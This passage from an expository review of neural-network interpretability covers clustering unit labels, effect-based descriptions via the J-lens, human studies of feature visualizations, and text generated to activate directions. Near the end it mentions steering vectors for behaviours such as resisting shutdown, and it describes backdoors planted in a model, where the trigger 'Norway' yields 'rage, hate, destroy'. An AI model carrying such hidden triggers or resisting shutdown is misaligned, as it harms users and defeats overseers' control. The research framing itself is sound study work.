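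Too many clusters do little harm when the labels are nearly identical, as they were for the unit that responds to time, because the reader can see that they agree. They do more harm when the labels differ because the texts differ in ways that don't affect the unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the labels for a unit were often almost as different from each other as labels chosen at random from different units. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are more diverse than in other models, but many of the differences may come from poor labels rather than separate meanings, since the average label in that model had an AUC of only 0.52.

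Five clusters can also be too few. If only three of the 1,000 excerpts were about card games, k-means would probably put them in a cluster with other texts. They might then be missing from Gemini's input, which includes only the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster.

Like the simulation score, the AUC can be high even when a description leaves out some of what activates the unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The label "Socrates" would have an AUC close to 1, because texts about Socrates activate the unit and random texts almost never do. A better test would also take new inputs that activate the unit and check whether each fits at least one of its descriptions.

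There may be no single correct number of descriptions for a unit. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity in relation to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. Turtles, divers, whales and sharks are four concepts at one level, but at a coarser level they are one concept, things found underwater. A practical rule would be to add a description only if it improves predictions of the unit's activation on new inputs. For the bridge unit, adding the card game meets this test, but splitting river bridges into stone and steel probably doesn't.

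### Grouping inputs by what caused the response

PRISM uses another model to group similar texts, so it may separate texts that the network under study processes in the same way. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) instead groups inputs by how the network produced a neuron's response. For each of the 100 images that most activated a neuron, it calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed, then splits the images into two groups according to these contributions.

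One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, in images that might also contain aeroplanes or boats. When Dreyer and colleagues compared the images by all the activations in the neuron's layer, the aeroplanes and boats made the images seem more different than they were in the respects that affected this neuron. Comparing only the contributions to the neuron's own response reduced the problem. Across neurons, grouping images by contributions also produced more coherent sets than grouping by activations, as judged by a separate image model, whether there were three, four or five groups.

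*DUNE* combines this approach with HDBSCAN and divides a unit's weights among its groups, so that the activations of the new subunits add up exactly to the original unit's activation. In the image network DINOv2, some units formed one group and stayed whole, while others split into as many as eight subunits. A single concept describing each subunit predicted its activation on new images with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the original units. Dividing the weights at random worked much less well than dividing them by contributions, so the improvement did not come merely from having more units.

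Even this method doesn't give a definite count. DUNE split the Gemma neuron into 19 subunits and two others in the same model into 24 each. But for their comparisons, the researchers chose the version with a total closest to 25 subunits per neuron, to match the size of the competing dictionaries. The counts therefore reflect that choice at least as much as the number of meanings each neuron has.

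Contributions can still distinguish cases that look identical in the texts alone. In the first of the two possible networks behind the bridge unit, with activation ReLU(9x₁ + 5x₂), the contributions are (9, 0) for a clear river sentence and (0, 5) for a clear card sentence, which have a cosine of 0. In the second network, with activation ReLU(9x₁ + 4x₂ − 4), they are (9, 4) and (9, 0), with a cosine of 0.91, because most of the response to both sentences comes from the likelihood that the next word is "bridge". PRISM would sort the sentences in the same way for both networks. Grouping by contributions supports two descriptions for the first network and perhaps only one for the second, although a moderator looking for card games would want the two topics listed separately for both.

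## The case for describing a unit by its effects

A maximal input, a list of examples and a set of cluster labels all describe when a unit is active. Contributions from the previous layer explain why it is active. On the effects view, all of these descriptions leave out what the unit does to the rest of the network.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical input weights and biases. Their activations are equal on every input, so any description of the inputs that activate one also fits the other. But one neuron might make the model more likely to refuse a request and the other more likely to comply. Someone who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour needs to know what effect each neuron has.

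### What a neuron adds

The output side of a language model's neuron is much simpler than its input side. A neuron with activation a changes the residual stream from h to

h + a · w

where w is the neuron's fixed output vector. Whatever the text, the neuron can only add a longer or shorter copy of w, or of its reverse when the activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When researchers steer a model, they decide when to add the vector and how much of it to add. For a neuron, the text determines both.

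Researchers can also look up w in the network's weights without running the network on any text, so w doesn't vary with the choice of dataset, unlike the apparent meaning of the BERT neuron. They still have to work out what w means.

### Reading the vector as words

To make such a vector readable, researchers translate it into words. At the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to a vector from an earlier layer, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to avoid that assumption. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would alter the last layer at position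 t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They then average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for a neuron's vector w are U · J_ℓ · w. Adding w would, on average, make the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens, either immediately or later in the text.

Averaging across contexts separates a vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single prompt. It also hides effects that vary between contexts. If a vector raised the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 1 in the other half, the average would be 0 and "yes" would not appear near the top of the list.

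The J-lens's readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and it covers only concepts that a single token can express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to positions whose derivatives corrupt the average. Their version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and learns how to weight the matrices. The learned weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, this version identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

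For longer phrases, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that proposes candidate concepts using the input text and the tokens from an existing lens. On 2,400 multi-step reasoning prompts, the method ranked the right concept in its top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from a variant called the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. But because the candidates come partly from the input text, the resulting descriptions are not based on effects alone.

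Some of a unit's effects may not correspond to any words. According to the paper that introduced the J-lens, most of a model's features lie outside the part of its activations that the lens can read. Likely examples are features that track a word's part of speech or the length of a line. A neuron that contributes only to such features could be very important to the model's computation without producing a readable list of words.

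It is also uncertain how widely the J-lens works. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-lens clearly finds something significant inside models, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports failing to reproduce the results on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

### Unrelated inputs with one output

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine the belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Most of the evidence for that belief concerned the inputs that activate a neuron. They looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

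A neuron for "John" in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how unrelated inputs can lead to a single output. It contributes the name both in texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in texts about the fourth Gospel. A reader who saw only the texts, and not the neuron's effect, might conclude that it mixes computer security with religion.

The neuron also shows why a description of effects has to include the sign of the activation. One of its two weighted sums acts as a gate for the other, and the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of w. Reversing a vector reverses the order of its scores, so applying the J-lens to w itself would show the words that the neuron makes less likely.

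The 1% figure concerns concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time, so the other 99% of neurons may still respond to more than one thing. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes one concept however varied its inputs are. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would presumably also fall in the 99%, because it never adds both at once. The result is compatible with earlier reports of neurons that respond to unrelated texts, but it challenges the inference that these neurons pass on a mixture of meanings.

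Tigges and colleagues cite Murphy and Medin's work on human categories in support of describing neurons by their computational roles. Members of a category may share a role without looking alike. A brick and a full mug look different, but either will stop papers from blowing off a desk.

The parallel is weaker for the "John" neuron, because a shared name is a less informative kind of role. Someone who learns that an object can serve as a paperweight can infer that it is fairly heavy and will stay where it is put. A person who learns that a neuron adds "John" can predict one word, but can infer almost nothing about the people or programs with that name.

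### Steering an image network

Researchers can change the activation of a unit in an image network and observe the effect, even though such units don't directly promote words. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, did this with models that combine an image network and a language model. They gave each model a blank white image, added the direction of one dictionary feature to the image network's activations at every position, and asked the language model to describe what it saw. Because the image was blank, the content of the answer should come mainly from the feature.

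Ferrando and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that the same model wrote after seeing the five images that activated the feature most. A third method combined the two by showing the model the five images and adding the feature's direction. To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures that matched it, then calculated the AUC by comparing the feature's activations on these pictures and on random photographs.

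| Method | AUC, Gemma 3 | AUC, InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, active regions highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images and steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst, but the test favours examples because it measures how well a description predicts what activates the feature. The paper's other scores measure this too, though steering did about as well as examples on one of them. A description could be right about what a feature does and still score badly. A fairer comparison would also measure how well each description predicts the change in the model's answers when the feature is strengthened. The combined method's success is more informative because it shows that a feature's effects contain information about its inputs that the top images leave out.

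Some of that information concerns accompanying objects, such as the dog's face that usually appears with a dog's eye. For one feature, the description based on top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which one of their scores differed most between the two methods. In InternVL3-14B, descriptions based on highlighted images mistook a background for an animal for 125 of these features, while descriptions from steering never did. Because the features were selected for this difference in scores, such mistakes are probably rarer among features in general. Hiding the inactive parts of the images, instead of highlighting the active ones, reduced the number from 125 to 19 without steering.

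Hiding parts of an image cannot separate two properties that occur in the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe two features that were active on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images. One registered whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. To tell such features apart, they multiplied a feature's activation z by a number γ, which changes the activation vector of a patch of the image from h to

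h + (γ − 1) · z · w

where w is the feature's direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. Another network then turned the altered activations back into an image, so that a viewer could see what had changed.

Gu and colleagues tested whether these images help someone predict a feature's activation. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can also process images, different kinds of evidence about each of 1,000 features, then asked it which of two new images activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features from the image network DINOv3 on three of the four datasets.

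| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of top images | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and altered images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The altered images helped slightly with birds and cars but made the answers worse on ImageNet, whose photographs are much more varied. Real images with low activations helped more than altered images did on all four datasets, and with a second image network too. An exemplar theorist could reasonably reply that choosing better examples provides most of the benefit expected from intervention. Still, adding altered images to both kinds of real image raised accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases, so the altered images contain some information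 that the real ones lack.

A feature's measured effects also depend on which network responds to the change. Gu and colleagues produced the altered images with a decoder that is not part of the network under study. The images show how changing a feature's direction affects that decoder, and the original network may use the direction differently. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem because their language model normally receives the image network's activations. But their descriptions depend on how well the language model can put an unusual activation into words, and larger language models produced better descriptions.

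### One word with two meanings

Units with the same output can still differ in important ways. A security analyst who used the description "adds the word 'John'" to find conversations about password cracking would get many false alarms from conversations about Bible study. The J-lens also cannot distinguish the two senses of "bridge", because both use the same token.

A defender of the effects view can reply that the two meanings belong to the neuron's inputs and not to its output. If its activation is 7 in a text about a river and 7 in a text about cards, it adds 7w to the residual stream both times. Later layers may well treat the two texts differently, but that difference must come from other information in the stream.

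But later layers can still use the same contribution in different ways. Suppose that the bridge unit sets a signal s to 1 in both texts, and that a neuron in a later layer computes

ReLU(s + r − 1)

where r is 1 in texts about rivers and 0 in other texts. The later neuron has an activation of 1 in the river text and 0 in the card text. Switching off the bridge unit changes the later neuron's activation in the river text only. The unit adds the same vector in both texts, but the vector has an extra effect in one of them. A single list of words describes what the unit adds, while a full account of its effects would have to cover the contexts in which later units use it.

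Longer readings can recover some distinctions that don't show in the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of two counting problems with the same answer. The method's readings included "combinations formula" and "permutations without repetition", so they distinguished ways of reasoning that can't be told apart from the answers alone. But these readings describe the model's whole activation vector and don't show what each neuron contributed.

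### Effects that change with strength

Describing a unit by one effect also assumes that a stronger activation produces more of the same effect. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Under it, the length of a vector along a direction shows how strongly a feature is present, and adding two vectors combines their features. Anthropic researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations are not linear in this sense.

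*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents two experiments on language models that contradict both parts of this idea. In one, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector and four magnitudes, such that adding the vector at each magnitude steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with a negative tone. In the other, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

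Ordinary neurons are enough to produce such behaviour. Suppose that v has length 1 and that three neurons in a later layer measure how much of it is present, with different biases. The next layer can then combine them as

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

This combination equals 1 when α is 2, and 0 when α is 4 or more. Three more neurons, with biases of −3, −4 and −5, give a second combination that equals 0 when α is 2 and 1 when α is 4. If the first combination makes the text gloomy and the second makes it rhyme, the same direction has one effect when α is 2 and an unrelated effect when α is 4.

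The J-lens would not detect this, because U · J_ℓ · (αv) = α · U · J_ℓ · v. Doubling the vector doubles every score without changing their order, so all four of Hewitt's magnitudes would produce the same list of words.

One can object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because optimization selected them for having this property, much as it can find images that fool a classifier but that no camera would produce. Directions that a model uses in its ordinary computation might behave more regularly. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as averages of activations or the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer models better. Hewitt also challenges anyone who makes this objection to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

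Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments show that a direction alone need not determine an effect, but they don't show how often a neuron's effect changes over its normal range of activations. A neuron's vector is learned in the network's own training, so the objection about naturalness is a stronger defence of neurons than of steering vectors in general. Switching a neuron off, as Shone and Dunlap did, also tests its contribution at the strength it had in the text.

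Experiments that push a neuron much harder are less reliable. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how the language model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when researchers pushed each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down. About 4% of the 884,736 replies identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, the reply was "I am a smallpox virus". But the researchers added vectors 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, which contains the contributions of every earlier layer. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the researchers changed only how they batched the prompts. They also warn that a neuron may have different effects on other prompts.

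A more informative test would vary a neuron's activation within its normal range and across many contexts. For the bridge unit, the test would set the activation to values such as 4, 6 and 9 in texts about rivers, cards and other subjects, and check each time whether "bridge" still gains most. If another word gained most at 9, the unit would need a separate description for strong activations, even if the texts that produced them were all about the same thing.

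## How well the maximum predicts a unit's other responses

A description based on the input that most activates a unit is useful only if it also helps people predict the unit's responses to other inputs. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people, and later language models, either optimized or real inputs and asking what else would activate the unit.

### Choosing between two photographs

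*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on units in the middle of a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the one that strongly activated it. For reference, they also saw nine other images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either feature visualizations or photographs.

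The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Lucky guesses make these scores look closer than they are. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

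k + (1 − k)/2

On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with visualizations (82% accuracy) and 84% of trials with photographs (92% accuracy), and guessed in the rest.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, the way many papers present a unit, accuracy was 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs, so extra photographs helped much more than extra visualizations. Experts did no better than other participants. Channels that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

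One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it doesn't show that participants understood the unit, since someone who has seen nine clocks can pick out a tenth without realizing that the unit responds to curves.

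The test also provides little information about responses between the extremes. Someone who thinks the bridge unit responds only to river crossings would get a perfect score on it, because the strongest sentence is always about a river and the weakest never is. If the test instead paired each of the nine bridge sentences with an inactive one, the same person would still score about 83% despite missing one of the unit's two topics. They would be right about all six river sentences and, by guessing, about half of the three card sentences.

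### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of the maximal input could accept these results and still argue that visualizations are better at showing what causes a response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested that claim. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They covered a square 90 pixels wide in each copy, choosing the position that reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce the activation more than covering an ear.

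The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions. One group saw nine visualizations and another saw nine photographs. A third saw a mixture, and a fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The last group saw no reference images.

Accuracy was 68% with visualizations, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of image, and 60% with no images. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. For example, always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

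The experiment found no causal advantage for optimized images, but it might have missed a small one. A square of fixed size can't always cover an eye without covering much of the face, and visualizations are supposed to be good at separating the two. The scores also depend on how well people understand the images. A visualization could isolate the cause of a response perfectly and still not help someone who can't understand it.

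### More networks and harder choices

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-choice test on 767 units from nine image networks and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than visualizations did in all seven networks tested with both. The other two networks were vision transformers, for which there was no accepted visualization method. One network was trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its visualizations less noisy. They helped people more than the ordinary version's visualizations did, but photographs still helped far more.

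The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and paired these with weakly activating photographs that were also less extreme. They left the reference images unchanged. Accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test visualizations.

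This is the most direct evidence from image networks on how well the maximum predicts a unit's other responses, and it suggests that the prediction is poor. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than almost all others do, yet people who had seen the visualizations could barely recognize it as strongly activating. People who had seen lists of top-activating examples did nearly as badly. However, the strongest version of the exemplar view requires examples at several levels of activation, and none of these three studies gave participants such a list.

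Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because the images that produce a unit's strongest responses might be of a different kind from those that produce slightly weaker ones. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the two sets of images probably belonged together. This isn't conclusive, because the bridge unit's scores also fall without a gap from the sentences about rivers to those about cards.

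### Comparing activations inside the network

People's mistakes may reflect their own limits as well as those of the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore devised a check that doesn't involve people. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs do.

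They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit gives the score for a known class, and made a visualization for each class they tested. They then compared how visualizations and photographs activated earlier layers. For each pair of images, they ranked a layer's units by their activation for each image and correlated the two rankings. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

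In the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. A visualization for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third of the network.

Visualizations are meant to leave out backgrounds and other things that merely accompany the cause of a unit's response, which would explain some of the gap between them and photographs. But units that respond to eyes in photographs should also respond to a visualization that shows a cat's eyes, and the low similarity extended well into the middle of the network. The check covers only visualizations of last-layer units, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. They also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations unrelated to its behaviour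 on ordinary images.

### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues then considered what a visualization could guarantee if the search worked perfectly. Suppose that someone knows a unit's exact maximum and minimum, along with an input that produces each, and wants to predict the activation f(x) for a new input x. Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

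They proved that if we know only that f is a neural network, no method of predicting from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any such method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the method's largest error is at least this big. No such method can even guarantee to identify correctly whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

They obtained similar negative results for much simpler functions, including weighted sums of two or more inputs. Two such sums show the problem:

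f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y and g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Here x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1.

| Input (x, y) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the minimum of both | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the maximum of both | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two functions have the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs, but their values at (1, 0) are 0.9 and 0.1. Any single prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this error rises to at least 0.49, nearly the largest error from always guessing the midpoint.

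If x measures fur and y measures eyes, the same input, with fur and eyes at full strength, maximizes both units, even though f responds almost entirely to fur and g almost entirely to eyes. This weakens the argument that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside it, because even a perfect search can include something that barely affects the unit.

The example depends on limiting x and y separately, just as each pixel has a limited brightness range. If we instead fix the length of (x, y) at 1, the maximal inputs are about (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g, which show that f depends more on x and g more on y. For a weighted sum with a limit on total length, the maximal and minimal inputs and their values determine the whole formula. The search that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 also fixed the input's length, but the units they studied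 were not simple weighted sums of pixels.

A different limit on the inputs doesn't help for networks in general, because the maximum doesn't determine how quickly the response falls away from it. Consider two units that receive one input x between 0 and 1, with activations x and ReLU(10x − 9). Both have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.

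A worst-case theorem shows that such pairs of units can exist, but not how common they are in trained networks. It rules out only a guarantee that holds for every unit and every input. People who saw visualizations in the 2020 experiment predicted responses far better than chance, so the extremes of real units do contain some information about how those units respond to other images.

### A more typical image

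Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, responded to an earlier version of these criticisms. They argue that any test set has the same weakness that the theorem shows in visualizations, since two networks can behave identically on every image in the set and differ on an image outside it. They conclude that visualizations should complement tests on data, not replace them.

The argument applies to lists of examples too, since no list could rule out a surprising response to a sentence about a dental bridge. But if a description correctly predicts a unit's response to 95 of 100 randomly chosen texts, we can estimate how often it will be wrong about similar texts, even though we can't rule out a serious mistake about any particular one. We can't get such an estimate from a maximal input, because the search doesn't draw it from the texts that the network receives.

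To answer the criticism about unnatural activations, Tagade and Rumbelow changed the search to optimize pixels directly, penalize large differences between neighbouring pixels, and apply stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling. They tried 125 combinations of these transformations on the class "goldfish" and kept the one that produced the most natural activations.

They tested the method on 11 other classes in two networks, representing each class by the average activations over 100 photographs. The table shows the mean, over all layers, of the rank correlation with that average.

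| Image | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The optimized images were closer to the class average than individual photographs were, so optimized images don't have to produce unnatural activations. However, an image that combines the typical attributes of a class should match an average more easily than a photograph with its own background and lighting. Tagade and Rumbelow explicitly wanted their images to combine the features of most photographs in a class, which makes these images more like prototypes in the psychologists' sense than ordinary maximal inputs are.

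They also used the images to predict the network's mistakes. The image for "academic gown" in ResNet-18 included a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard" showed a face much less clearly. They predicted that the network would recognize gowns less reliably on people with darker skin, and that it would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. Accuracy on gowns was 72.5% for people with lighter skin and 60% for people with darker skin. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one.

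These are predictions about new photographs, which is what critics of the maximal input had asked for. The difference for gowns is weak evidence, because it could easily arise by chance with about 50 photographs in each group. The method also covers only output units, whose classes are known. For a unit in the middle of a network, researchers would have to choose photographs by how strongly they activated the unit, so they would be using real examples to decide what the optimized image should look like.

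### Text written to activate a direction

Until recently, searches for maximal inputs worked much less well on text than on images. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates whatever direction it receives.

They started with a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B, which they call a metamodel. They add a direction v to the copy's activations at one position in its prompt, and the copy then writes a short text. The original model, which they leave unchanged, reads the text, and the researchers compare its activation vector h at each token with v:

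score = the highest value of cos(v, h) at any token

The copy first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and matching texts. Reinforcement learning then made higher-scoring texts more likely. Half of the training data came from real activations and half from directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and neither used human labels.

The generated texts scored higher than real ones. The researchers took target activation vectors from documents that the copy had not seen and measured the cosines after subtracting the model's average activation. With one generated text per target, the average cosine was 0.76, and with the best of eight it was 0.82. The best passage in a collection of 10 million tokens averaged only 0.57, and doubling the collection added about 0.025. The generated texts were roughly as fluent as ordinary web text, unlike the strings of unrelated words that older search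 methods often produce.

### Strong activations and narrow descriptions

The method clearly works as a search for strong activations. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues next tried it on 512 features from a dictionary they had not used in training, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89% of the time. For 30% of the features, the best text was expected to produce a higher activation than any passage in the 10-million-token collection.

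To test whether these texts explain the features, the researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5 either the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts or the 16 strongest passages from the collection, and asked it to describe the feature. It then used each description to judge 40 new passages per feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, at various strengths, and half did not.

| Examples behind the description | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Average of the two |
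|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.680 |
| Corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 0.810 |

Descriptions based on generated texts were almost never too broad, but they missed most of the passages that activated the feature. One feature responded to reports of scientific findings. Its four strongest generated texts were all variations on an analysis that had identified many known compounds or similar items, and Claude described the feature as a template about known and novel compounds. The corpus passages mentioned genes for various diseases, a cancer drug and newly detected variants, and they produced a much broader description, about discoveries. The description from generated texts scored 0.62 and the one from corpus passages scored 0.88, even though the best generated text activated the feature more strongly than any corpus passage.

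Narrow descriptions can help when the feature is narrow. For a feature that responds to "perpetuate" and related words, the description based on generated texts scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the one based on corpus passages. This was one of the most favourable cases for using generated texts.

The researchers attribute the poor descriptions to a lack of variety. A measure that estimates the number of distinct texts in a set gave 2.2 for eight generated texts for a feature and 2.9 for eight corpus passages. Training rewards whichever text best matches the direction and does not reward covering different cases. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 generated texts raised the score only from 0.680 to at most 0.694, possibly because all 64 show much the same aspect of a feature.

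The maximum missed other kinds of strong response as well as weak ones. The descriptions based on generated texts accepted fewer active passages at every level of activation, and the gap was still 29 percentage points in the strongest group.

Some of the gap may come from the test. As in the experiments with photographs, the new passages came from the same kind of source as the real examples, and nobody ran the reverse test with generated texts. Claude also had nearly twice as much text to read when it worked from corpus passages. It refused to describe a feature more often when it worked from generated texts, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of features, but the gap was almost the same on the features they shared.

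The method also failed to activate 6.5% of features with any of the 64 texts. Failures were concentrated among rare features. The best of eight texts activated features in the rarest quarter 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in each of the other three quarters. The failure rate was 29% for features that depend on a position in a list or table and 0.1% for features about a topic.

Text that activates a feature for the third item in a list needs the right structure, which makes it harder to write than text about a topic. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the direction alone doesn't specify that structure. A language model that saw 16 real passages instead of the direction wrote texts that activated the rarest features about 85% of the time. The passages therefore contained information about these features that the metamodel could not recover from the direction.

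### Why generated texts do better on steering vectors

The results were very different for steering vectors. The researchers built 334 vectors by averaging the activations for 48 texts that expressed a concept and subtracting the average for 48 texts that did not. They gave another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, eight texts for each vector and asked it to choose the right concept from a list of ten. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with generated texts and 61.4% of the time with the strongest corpus passages. With only one generated text, it chose correctly 93.7% of the time.

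The generated texts also did better for 119 vectors that researchers had trained to produce particular behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, scoring 83.7% against 51.3%. Both methods did worse on concepts from code and mathematics.

One reason for the contrast with dictionary features is that the tasks require different knowledge. The judge needs to recognize what is most characteristic of a direction to choose a concept from a list, but it needs to know the limits of what the feature responds to when sorting new passages. A text about a river crossing would be enough for the judge to pick "bridges" from a list that also contained cookery and tax law, but it would not help the judge predict the bridge unit's response to a card game.

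Researchers construct a steering vector from texts about one concept, so the vector usually has no second meaning that a single text could miss. A dictionary feature is instead learned during training, and nobody knows beforehand how varied its activating inputs are.

Corpus search is probably also at a greater disadvantage with steering vectors. Unlike a dictionary feature, a steering vector has a highest-ranked passage in any collection, even if that passage matches it only for incidental reasons. For a vector about removing safety precautions, the top passage was about the Torah. Vectors for concepts in the same genre also pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.73. The wrong answers on the list came from the same genre, so a text had to match a vector closely to show which concept the vector stood for.

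Methods that don't search for maximal inputs also did well on this test. A model trained to describe activations in words reached 92.8%, about the same as the generated texts, and the J-lens reached 85.3% by listing the words that a vector makes more likely. The generated texts' high score shows that they identify a concept well. The judge never had to predict an activation, so the score doesn't show whether the texts would help anyone do so.

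### Reading backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 48 of them into Qwen3.6-27B, 32 triggered by an ordinary word and 16 by a three-digit code. In one, the word "Norway" led the model to write "rage, hate, destroy".

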